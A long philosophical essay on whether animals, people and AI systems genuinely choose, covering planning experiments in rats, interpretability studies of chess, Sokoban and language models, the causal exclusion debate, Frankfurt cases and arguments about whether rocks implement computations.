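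However, a player could produce the same pattern with the rule "if the blue screen has just paid, pick B". This is a situation-action rule like "go towards the fruit", but the situation now includes what happened in the last round. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones in some versions of the game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also points out that people had little reason to look ahead in the original version, because doing so hardly increased their winnings.

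Later results vary. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* again found a mixture of the two strategies, in people with alcohol use disorder. But *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based planning in the two-step game, either in patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes or in comparison participants. The same patients looked less far ahead than comparison participants in Four-in-a-Row, a more complicated board game, and played it worse. Brain damage is a crude intervention, but this result links looking ahead to what people do, which the two-step game alone can't do.

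### Rats at a fork

McCarthy also described brain evidence that would change his mind about frogs. Part of a frog's brain might respond differently to the tastes of different flies. If the frog saw two flies, this area responded as if the frog were tasting first one and then the other, and the frog then consistently caught the kind it preferred, he would accept that it had compared them.

Rats seem to represent possible paths before choosing one, which is something like the first half of comparing actions. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out which place their activity represents, and sometimes it is not where the rat is. In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) found that when rats reached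 a decision point in a maze, the represented place moved ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that a rat's brain can represent possible paths in turn while the rat is running. The rats had to choose the correct arm at a fork without any signal to guide them. As they approached the fork, activity in the hippocampus often alternated between representing the left arm and the right, for about an eighth of a second each. Individual cells were more likely to fire on every other cycle before the fork than on the way back, which suggests that the alternation is related to the choice.

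But the represented arm didn't reliably predict which way the rat turned. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* used patterns of brain activity that unfold over the whole run to predict rats' choices well above chance, even before the fork. Such activity could reflect a decision the rat has already made, so it doesn't show that the rat compared its options.

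The alternation may also be a general way of scanning the surroundings. Kay says in Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* that some cycles represented the rat turning back, which it had no obvious reason to consider. *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes sweeps to the left and right in the same network of brain areas. According to The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, these sweeps follow an internal signal that swings about 30 degrees to either side of the rat's heading, even when the rat is just moving around. To test whether the sweeps are more flexible than this, the same laboratory compared rats looking for crumbs with rats chasing food on a string. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s navigation circuit* (Vollan,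 Schellenberger and colleagues) reports that the sweeps adapt to circumstances.

These recordings show that a rat's brain represents several possible paths, but not that the rat compares them to choose which way to turn. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They interrupted brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus of awake rats, and the rats became worse at choosing the correct arm of a maze. The bursts help rats choose, but interrupting all of them doesn't reveal what any of them represented. A better test would be to alter a rat's brain activity so that one arm seems worse, and see whether the rat takes the other.

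### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can intervene much more easily in an artificial neural network than in a brain, because they can read and overwrite any of the network's internal values. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess engine Leela that suggests moves from the current position without a separate search. They gave it a puzzle and a slightly altered version, then copied its internal activity for one square from the altered version into the original. This made little difference for most squares, but it often made the network much less likely to find the correct first move when the square was the destination of a later move in the solution.

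In positions with a single best line, a simple decoder trained on the network's activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. So the network represents future moves, and in some positions these representations affect the move it makes now.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which the network seems to find the solution partway through its calculation and then drop it, and argues that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead. Similarly, a person may see that a queen sacrifice wins but be unable to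 bring herself to play it.

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They found internal activity that represented where the network was going to move itself and the boxes, and watched these plans form. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed to match. The network also did better with extra computing time. Its planning resembled a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

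Language models can plan too, at least over short stretches. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted activity for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

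Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may list several options and their consequences. But the written comparison may not determine the answer. In 2023, when Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, the answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

In the Sokoban and rhyme experiments, changing the plan changed the action. The recordings of rats at a fork do not show such an effect. But a plan could come from a comparison or from something simpler. To show that a comparison was responsible, researchers would have to change the value the network assigned to one result, without editing the plan directly, and see whether the plan changed. The lever and chain experiment did almost exactly this with rats. Apart from people, then, the clearest cases of a comparison causing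 an action are programs whose search we can read in their code and, with less certainty, rats that have not practised for too long. The Sokoban network is a strong candidate because its planning resembles a search.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

To compare the results of its actions, an agent needs some way of predicting them. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. "Good enough" means that the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible agent, stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

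The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a stiff lock that opens on 70% of attempts. We tell an agent to try the key 100 times and let it aim for either at most k openings or more than k. A competent agent will aim for more than k if k is 40, and at most k if k is 90. It will change its aim when k is about 70, so its choices reveal the lock's probability of opening even if we know nothing about the agent's internal workings. We can do the same for its other actions and build a model of its world. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, because it never has to plan for a goal like this.

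The theorem applies to agents of any design, including a gigantic look-up table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. We could extract the lock's probability from this table in the same way, although the table never predicts what the lock will do. So the theorem shows that a capable agent's choices must contain the information needed for a comparison, but not that the agent compares anything.

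### Similar results, different workings

A rat's hippocampus represents the two arms of a maze in turn, many times a second. Leela's network represents later moves at different squares of the board within a single pass through its layers. Both processes may help to select an action by its results, but they don't necessarily work in the same way. Even two artificial networks that learned the same game, Planko, from similar boards solved it differently. Such differences matter more for using one system to explain the other than for deciding whether each is an agent in the minimal sense.

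Most of the tasks are also narrow. Leela's network looks ahead only in chess, and the Sokoban network has only moved boxes. Language models handle a far greater range of subjects, but the rhyme experiment tested one line of verse at a time. Animals have limits too, and *The prefrontal cortex* reports that rhesus monkeys need more than three months of daily practice to carry out a three-move plan with 90% success. The driver can compare two routes, two jobs or two places to live without training for each.

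Training gave the Sokoban network its goal of getting boxes onto targets, and natural selection gave rats their taste for food. Whether an agent's goals must be its own in some stronger sense is a separate question. But a rat's goals also change with the state of its body. After a large meal, it may stop working for a food it wanted an hour earlier, whereas the Sokoban network's goal stays the same however many boxes it has pushed.

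## Do an agent's reasons make a difference, or only the physics beneath them?

When a rat has eaten its fill of pellets and stops pressing the lever, we naturally say it stopped because it no longer wants them. A physiologist who knew enough could also explain its behavior by tracing its movements back through muscles and neurons, without mentioning what it wants. If the neurons are enough to explain the movements, it is hard to see what the wanting adds. The same problem arises for a program's goals and the transistors that run the program.

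### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, who raised the pairing problem for souls, also turned this worry into an argument against many physicalists. His target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states without being identical to them. For the driver who takes her car so that she can shop on the way home, the argument runs as follows:

1. Her intention to take the car depends on the state of her brain. But the two are not identical, because she could have had the same intention with her neurons in a slightly different state.
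2. Given her surroundings, the state of her neurons is sufficient for her movements, as causal closure leads us to expect.
3. If one state is sufficient for an effect, no other state that depends on it also causes that effect. Kim called this the exclusion principle. (It makes an exception for independent causes, such as two snipers' bullets, but her intention is not independent of her neurons.)
4. Her intention therefore does not cause her to take the car.

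*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim was sure that intentions and other mental states are causes, so he concluded that non-reductive physicalism is false. On his view, the driver's intention can move her only if it is a physical state.

The argument applies equally well to a chess program. The program's goals can't change unless something in the circuits changes, slightly different voltages could carry the same goals, and the voltages are sufficient to produce the move. If the argument shows that the program's goals make no difference, it shows the same about the driver's intention, so it can't show that people act for reasons and computers don't.

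### Causes that make a difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies think that the exclusion principle goes wrong about what a cause is. In List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. C causes E if two counterfactuals are true:

- If C were present, E would be present.
- If C were absent, E would be absent.

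In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at red things of any shade, and it pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was sufficient to make the pigeon peck. But if the target hadn't been crimson, it would probably have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. If the target hadn't been red, the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. So the redness made the difference, even though the target was red only by being crimson.

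Their main case comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that plans reaching movements. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A firing rate is an average, so many different sequences of spikes can give the same rate.

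Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and on this occasion a particular pattern of neural spikes realises that intention. The monkey wouldn't have reached for the fruit without the intention. But if that pattern hadn't occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would have reached anyway. So the intention made the difference to whether the monkey reached, even though the pattern was sufficient for the movement.

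List and Menzies don't claim that the more general property always makes the difference. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the exact shade would make the difference. We therefore need experiments to find out whether an intention or a particular neural state makes the difference.

The example also supports them less than it seems to, because the firing rate is a physical property too. It passes both tests, since the monkey wouldn't have reached for the fruit if the rate had been very different. So although the exact spikes don't matter, something physical may still make the difference. Shapiro (2011), in *Manipulações Mentais e o Problema da Exclusão Causal*, also doubts that their reply blocks the exclusion argument, because of problems with the idea that one mental state can have several physical realisations.

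This doesn't matter much for the driver, because either way she wouldn't have taken the car without her intention. If the intention is identical to some broad pattern of neural activity, it causes her movements because the pattern does, as Kim would say. If the pattern only realises the intention, the pattern and the intention both make a difference.

### A queen and a voltage

The same reasoning applies to a chess program. Suppose the program stores the value of its queen as the binary number 1001, which is 9, and a rook is worth 5. Taking a rook would lose its queen, so it considers a quiet move that neither wins nor loses material. The first digit of the queen's value is a 1 because a memory cell is at 1.07 volts, and the chip treats anything from 0.8 to 1.2 volts as a 1 and anything below 0.4 volts as a 0.

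| Voltage | Queen's value | Result of taking the rook | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (actual) | 1001 = 9 | 5 − 9 = −4 | quiet move |
| 1.03 | 1001 = 9 | 5 − 9 = −4 | quiet move |
| 0.10 | 0001 = 1 | 5 − 1 = +4 | takes the rook |

With the rest of the circuit as it is, 1.07 volts is sufficient for the quiet move. But if the voltage hadn't been exactly 1.07, it would probably have been slightly higher or lower, and the program would have made the same move. If the program had valued the queen at only 1, it would have taken the rook instead. So the queen's value makes a difference to the move in the same way that the monkey's intention makes a difference to its reach.

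The range from 0.8 to 1.2 volts also passes both tests on this chip, as the firing rate did in the monkey. Another chip might use different voltages, but the queen's value would play the same part in choosing the move. The look-up program for noughts and crosses stores only moves and has no such value.

### Making a difference without pushing

According to List and Menzies, Kim meant something stronger by causation than they do, namely production, in which a cause brings about its effect as one billiard ball sets another moving. A gardener who forgets to water her plants makes a difference to whether they die, but she doesn't produce their deaths in this sense. So even if List and Menzies are right about difference-making, they haven't refuted the principle Kim intended.

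They answer that neither Kim nor Anscombe, whose idea of causation he adopted, explains what production is. If production only means that the effect reliably follows the cause, a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. They add that scientists usually test whether a cause makes a difference, for example by comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't.

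Jonathan Schaffer points out a further problem for anyone who thinks that causes must push. When a nerve signal reaches a muscle fibre, calcium flows out of its store and shifts a protein that was preventing the fibre from contracting. The signal removes an obstacle, and the energy for the contraction is already in the muscle. If removing an obstacle doesn't count as causing, the driver's neurons don't cause her arm to move, and the exclusion argument was wrong to assume that they do. If it does count, production looks much more like making a difference.

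Kim may still be right that all causal production happens among particles. But when we ask whether the driver took the car because she needed food, we want to know whether she would have taken it if she hadn't needed any. To answer that, we need to know what made a difference to her action rather than what physically produced it.

### Brain activity before a decision

In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) use their reply against neuroscientists who deny free will. Sam Harris, for example, says that events in his brain chose coffee over tea while he merely witnessed the choice. In 1983 Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading to a movement began several hundred milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues later used brain scans to predict, seven to ten seconds in advance, which of two actions people would choose.

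A signal can help to predict an action without making the difference to whether it happens. List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that Libet's signal doesn't make that difference, partly because people can still call off the movement after the signal has begun. Someone might find earlier brain activity that does make the difference to what people intend, but that activity would be a cause of the intention, and the intention could still be a cause of the action.

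### List's three conditions

In his paper on AI, List says that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control. An agent has intentional agency if it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It has alternative possibilities if more than one course of action is sometimes open to it, and causal control if its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

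Alternative possibilities are the hardest of these to reconcile with determinism. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, rejects the legal philosopher Michael Moore's easy solution. Moore keeps the traditional compatibilist reading of "could have done otherwise" and adds that the person would have chosen otherwise had she wanted to badly enough. List objects that all this can be true even if it was impossible for her to act otherwise, in which case we can't plausibly blame her.

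List's own solution is to distinguish between levels. He argues that a description of the driver as an agent leaves out so much physical detail that both actions can remain open. He thinks the weather can likewise be indeterministic at its own level. The biologist Jerry Coyne replies in *More about Christian List’s confusing views of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that the weather is deterministic unless quantum events affect it.

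Coyne's reply assumes that only the physical level counts, which List denies. But List's account faces a related difficulty, because leaving out detail is enough to make several results possible in his sense. If we describe some cards only as "a shuffled pack", any card could be on top, even though the top card is already in place. Leaving out detail therefore can't be what makes someone a chooser. The driver differs from the pack because her reasons determine which action she takes, so List's account depends mainly on causal control.

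### When should we describe an AI system as an agent?

List tests whether an AI system meets his conditions by asking whether we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does. He gives the example of two taxi drivers, one who takes him to Victoria Station and another who takes him to King's Cross the next day. It would be extremely hard to say what the two journeys had in common in purely physical terms, but it is easy once we suppose that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there.

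His 2024 draft required that this kind of explanation be "explanatorily indispensable". The final version, from August 2025, requires only "good explanatory reasons". This is a weaker requirement, because we can have good reasons to use an explanation we could do without.

List thinks a chess computer fails his test for free will because we can redescribe it as a function from positions to moves. But he admits in a note that if this function has to include how the program scores positions, we may not have eliminated the choice. He may be conceding more than he intends. If the queen's value falls from 9 to 1, someone who describes the program as comparing moves has to change one number, while someone who only lists its move in each position has to rewrite much of the list. The description in terms of choice explains more, so the chess program may have a simple kind of free will even by List's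 standard.

The test also seems to make free will depend on what we know. If engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of an AI system that had baffled them, it would be odd to say that the system had just lost its free will. List can avoid this by treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. Researchers can then look for better evidence by changing a system's goals and seeing whether its actions change to match.

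List leaves open which current systems qualify as agents. A language model may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, which suggests that it lacks stable beliefs, though he regards whether it has them as largely an empirical question. Many systems act only when someone prompts them, but he doesn't count this against their agency, because it could be dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's.

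The philosopher Frank Martela is less cautious. He concludes that generative AI meets all three conditions for free will, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He examined two agents built on language models, but Neuroscience News explains that only Voyager, which plays Minecraft, exists, while the other is an imaginary drone. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that List's accounts of agency and alternatives are inadequate even for explaining free will in general. He objects that there may be no fact about exactly what an agent's beliefs and desires are about.

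### The device that does nothing

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that responsibility requires alternatives. In a version of his story, a man called Black wants the driver to take her car. He has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her decide to take it if she is about to decide to cycle. She decides on her own to take the car because she wants to shop, so the device does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that someone like her can be responsible for what she does even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

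His story is also a problem for counterfactual tests. Without any shopping to do, the driver would have been about to choose the bicycle, and the device would have made her take the car. Her action would have been the same whatever her reasons, as if she were following the rule "take the car". Yet in the actual case, she clearly took the car because she wanted to shop.

The simple difference-making test fails here too. The driver would have taken the car even without her wish to shop, so by that test the wish didn't cause her to take it. In a note, List and Menzies set aside cases with a back-up cause, which they say require a more sophisticated analysis.

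Black's device also poses a problem for List's requirement of alternative possibilities. List discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his views. List thinks Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning values he wasn't prepared to give up. This explanation doesn't apply to the driver, because she couldn't escape Black's device even by giving up her values.

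Robert Kane and David Widerker used a dilemma to defend the claim that responsibility requires alternatives. The device has to act before the driver decides. If some earlier sign guarantees what she will decide, her decision is determined in the story, and an incompatibilist won't agree that she is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, she could still have decided to cycle. This is a good defence for someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility, but it doesn't help compatibilists who rely on counterfactual tests, because they have no objection to stories in which decisions are determined.

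### Testing the mechanism

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a better answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They proposed testing the process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism, rather than the whole person. The driver took the car because of her own deliberation, so we imagine that deliberation running without interference but with different reasons. If the shop had been shut, her deliberation would have led her to cycle. The mechanism therefore responds to reasons, even though the driver couldn't have done otherwise.

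The same repair works for a chess computer. Suppose an engineer adds a second program that would replace any other move with the quiet one. The search picks the quiet move by itself, so the second program does nothing. The computer as a whole would have made that move whatever the queen was worth, but whether the search selected it depended on the queen's value.

Fischer and Ravizza also had to decide how responsive a mechanism must be. Requiring only that some sufficient reason to do otherwise would have changed the action is too weak. A driver who would leave her car at home if parking cost exactly £37, but not if it cost £38 or £50, would pass that test, though she is hardly responding to the price. They therefore require the mechanism to recognise reasons, including some moral reasons, in an understandable pattern. But the mechanism needs to lead to a different action in only one possible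 case, because people often see a good reason and fail to act on it.

An agent who can react to one reason may be unable to react to others. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a man whose fear of going outdoors is so strong that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if his house were on fire. His fear seems to leave him unable to attend the wedding, which counts against Fischer and Ravizza's view that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

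Their theory also needs a way to tell when the same mechanism is operating. If we describe the driver's mechanism as "deliberation by someone who wants to shop", it would lead her to take the car even if she had quite good reasons to cycle. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for choosing the right description and rely on intuition. The mechanism is easier to identify in a program, where the code separates the search from the program standing by. But a look-up table can also pass their test, as it can pass any test based only on responses.

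### Reasons that someone else installed

A mechanism can respond to reasons because someone else designed it to. *Free Will* describes Carly, who, because of an upbringing she couldn't control, steals cars without considering whether it is wrong. Mele imagined a case in which, unlike in Carly's, somebody planned the agent's action.

In Mele's story, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its present state. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she creates that egg. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it. He would have acted differently if he had had good enough reasons to, but Diana made sure he wouldn't have them.

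In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess in a deterministic world designs the fertilized egg that becomes Ernie so that he will perform a particular act decades later. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does. But chance could have produced the same egg, which raises Pereboom's question of why determinism alone wouldn't excuse him too.

Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. People make it their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. This condition can exclude someone whose values a brainwasher replaced overnight, but not Ernie, who grew up normally. Fischer accepts that Ernie can be responsible, because Diana's intentions don't change how he deliberates. It is convincing that Ernie acts for reasons, but harder to accept that Diana's plan doesn't affect how much blame he deserves.

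The engineers who built Deep Blue were more like ordinary parents than like Diana, because they couldn't foresee its moves. But a programmer could come closer to Diana's foresight. He could run a deterministic chess program on a particular position, adjust the queen's value until the program selected the move he wanted, and then enter the program in a game where he knew that position would arise. He would deserve the credit for that move, but the program would still compare moves during the game, and it would choose differently if the position were different.

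*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that the origin of a system's goals matters more than this. It claims that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", and that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. The paper is wrong to say that List rejects emergence, since List calls free will an emergent phenomenon. Part of its evidence is that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. This is evidence about how people use the term "free will", not about whether a system without feelings could revise its goals.

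Their practical worry is that developers will avoid blame by claiming that the system made the decision. List's account doesn't support that excuse, because he thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. The excuse would fail even if the system were responsible too. If Ernie's action harmed someone, Diana would be to blame for planning it, even if he shared the blame. A developer who deliberately built a system to cause harm would also be to blame.

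## Is a machine's computation a fact about it or an interpretation of it?

A chess program assigns its queen a value of 9 and compares the results of its moves, but an engineer who opened the computer would find only voltages. People decided that a certain pattern of voltages would stand for 9. If the program exists only in their interpretation, then so does the comparison, and the computer itself doesn't choose anything.

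The problem gets worse if people can interpret any object as running any program. A rock would then count as running both a program that looks ahead and a look-up table, so the difference in how the two are organised couldn't explain why only the first chooses, or even distinguish things that choose from rocks.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam, who did more than almost anyone to establish functionalism in the 1960s, turned against it in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out this argument in detail and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

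*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) illustrates the argument with a machine that Turing described. A wheel has three positions, q1, q2 and q3, and clicks round to the next one every second. Bishop matches these positions to the readings of a counter, such as a car's milometer. A rock works too, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. We can call its states in six successive seconds r1 to r6.

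| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| Wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |

Now suppose that, for the rock, "q1" means "r1 or r4", "q2" means "r2 or r5", and "q3" means "r3 or r6". The rock then goes through the same states as the wheel, in the same order. With a longer list, we could match a rock to a chess program in the middle of a game.

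John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind his desk was running WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not part of physics.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the reply that "r1 or r4" is an artificial grouping, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and artificial states that could support it.

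### Transitions that did not occur

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of the wheel and not the wheel's rules. Turing's wheel also has a brake, which holds it in position. If someone had applied the brake while the wheel was at q2, it would have stayed there. We could decide that covering the rock with a cloth counts as applying the brake, but we would have no reason to expect the covered rock to stay in a state we had labelled q2.

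Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable. If a cloud had passed over in the third second, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on our list.

Chalmers therefore says that a system implements an automaton only if, for every transition from a state P to a state Q in the automaton's rules, being in a state that corresponds to P would cause the system to enter one that corresponds to Q. This must hold even for states that the system never enters on a particular run.

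Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection and answered that counterfactuals depend on vague judgments about which imaginary situations are most like the actual one. But Chalmers's conditionals don't need such judgments, because they require the transition to follow however the system got into the first state, just as a law of nature holds whatever the circumstances.

### A clock, a dial and a notebook

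Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes from one state to the next, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B if it starts in either, and between C and D if it starts in either. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D, C, D. The dial is actually at 1, but if someone had set it to 2, the object would have made the other transitions correctly.

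The same trick works for any automaton that receives no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each one's starting state determines all its later states, whereas a person would respond differently if different things happened to her.

A clock and a dial can't imitate the wheel with its brake, because the clock keeps ticking even when someone applies the brake. But a notebook that just records whether the brake was off or on in each second can imitate it. If the wheel starts at q1, the record "off, on, off" corresponds to q3, because the wheel would have moved to q2, stayed there, and then moved to q3. We can label every possible record this way, and each new entry leads to a record with the right label. So the notebook satisfies all of Chalmers's conditionals, although it contains nothing like a wheel.

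His own example is a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. A second device works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we give the first device a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second device's computation. Likewise, a look-up program for noughts and crosses that kept a record of the game would count as implementing the program that looks ahead.

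### States with parts

To exclude these cases, Chalmers divides each state of a computation into parts. In a chess program, one part stores the queen's value, others store the position, and others hold the score of a move. The program's rules specify how each part's next value depends on the present values of the others. To implement the program, a computer must have a separate physical region for each part, and these regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

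A record of past inputs fails this test. To pass, the parts that hold the scores must change to match when someone changes only the queen's value from 9 to 1. The record has no separate region for the queen's value, so nobody could make that change.

Chalmers admits that a few false implementations still qualify. If a device copied the contents of every part into every other part at each step, each part would contain a complete history, which we could then label as before. But a device with three parts would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, and it would soon be larger than the universe. Chalmers thinks we should also exclude such a device on principle, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he doesn't know how to state this requirement exactly.

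Chalmers's test may also be too strict. Many computers move data around in memory, so the queen's value may not have a region of its own for long. He leaves open how far to relax the condition.

These are real gaps in the definition, but the rock still doesn't meet it. Nobody could find a region of the rock that stores a queen's value and change the rock's "move" by altering only that region.

A computer can implement several programs at once, and people choose which of them to describe. Chalmers accepts that computation depends on an observer in this weak sense. Similarly, a geographer can choose whether to describe a hill's height or its soil, but can't choose its height.

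### Removing the unused branches

Bishop accepts that a rock lacks a program's unused transitions, but he doesn't see how transitions that never occur could matter to experience. He imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it visual experiences, with a red square kept in front of its camera. Only one branch runs at each point where the program could branch. Bishop deletes the unused branches one by one until a single fixed sequence of steps remains.

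Deleting instructions that never run doesn't change what the robot says or does, or any step its computer goes through. If the robot's experience of red faded as they were deleted, the experience must have depended on instructions that never ran, which Bishop finds implausible. So he concludes that the last robot experiences whatever the first one did. But the last robot's computer just goes through a fixed sequence, and a counter or a rock can do that too. If running the right program were enough for experience, rocks would also have experiences, and Bishop takes this as a reason to deny that running a program is enough.

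Chalmers objected that the deletions make the robot insensitive to its surroundings. Bishop answered that a fault could do the same. If the robot's image store were stuck on a picture of a red square, the robot would report red whatever was in front of it, and we wouldn't expect its experience to disappear. This answer is weaker than it looks because the fault breaks only one link, and the rest of the program would still respond if someone changed the stored picture. Chalmers makes the same point about a person who can't see, hear or move. Signals to her visual cortex would still affect what her brain did next, but after Bishop's deletions a new picture would make no difference to what the robot did.

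### Maudlin's Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a similar problem in 1989 with a thought experiment about a machine called Olympia. In it, a computer made of water troughs and pipes runs a program that supposedly produces an experience. Olympia reproduces one run of that program much more simply, by moving an arm along a row of troughs arranged in advance so that each one fills or empties as the run requires.

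Maudlin then adds the missing transitions by attaching a copy of the original computer to each trough. A copy takes over only if its trough is not in the expected state. On this run every trough is as expected, so the copies do nothing. But with them attached, Olympia would respond correctly to other inputs. If rust jams the copies, Olympia loses this ability, even though the arm and the water move exactly as before.

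Maudlin doubted that jamming idle machinery could remove an experience, so he concluded that experience doesn't depend on which program a system runs. Chalmers did not try to answer this argument in his paper on rocks because he thought it needed separate treatment. The philosopher Colin Klein replied in 2008 that running a program depends on the dispositions of the parts actually at work. On this view, a machine can run a program on one input without all the parts it would need for other inputs.

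### Can a choice survive without its alternatives?

Both arguments assume that what someone experiences depends only on what is happening at the time. That is plausible for pain, but the ability to choose is a disposition. A swimmer asleep on the beach can still swim, and she would lose that ability if she broke both arms, even if she never went near the water again.

The chess program plays a quiet move instead of taking a rook, because taking it would lose the queen. The instruction to take the rook is therefore unused, and Bishop's procedure deletes it. The program still calculates the same score and plays the same move. But it would now play that move even if it valued the queen at only 1, so its comparison of the two moves no longer affects which one it plays.

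So it is not absurd to say that removing a program's unused branches destroys its ability to choose. Each deletion removes some of the situations in which the program would have acted differently, and after the last deletion none remain.

Someone may reply that a particular choice, unlike an ability, is an event. If the driver decided at eight o'clock to take the car, it seems we shouldn't have to look at what didn't happen. Frankfurt's story about the hidden device raised the same problem, and Fischer and Ravizza answered it by testing the process that actually produced the action instead of the whole person.

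A chess-playing Olympia reverses Frankfurt's case. The machine as a whole would respond to a different position, because its idle copies would take over. But the arm that produced the move was replaying an old game and would not have responded to anything. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, the machine did not choose that move, although it could have chosen another. So Olympia does show that a choice requires the right dispositions in the process that produces the action, not just somewhere in the machine.

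### Digits without a reader

Chalmers defines when a system implements a program, but by that definition almost everything implements some very simple program. Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. He says that a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs and internal states into outputs according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the mechanism is made of.

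The mechanism in a digital computer works on digits. As the philosopher Joseph Dewhurst summarises the account, digits belong to the same type if any given type of processor treats them the same way, and we identify processors by how they interact with digits. Neither definition depends on what the digits mean. For example, 1.03 volts and 1.07 volts count as the same digit because the next transistor responds to both the same way. Nothing in the rock responds the same way to r1 and r4, so they belong together only because we grouped them on our list.

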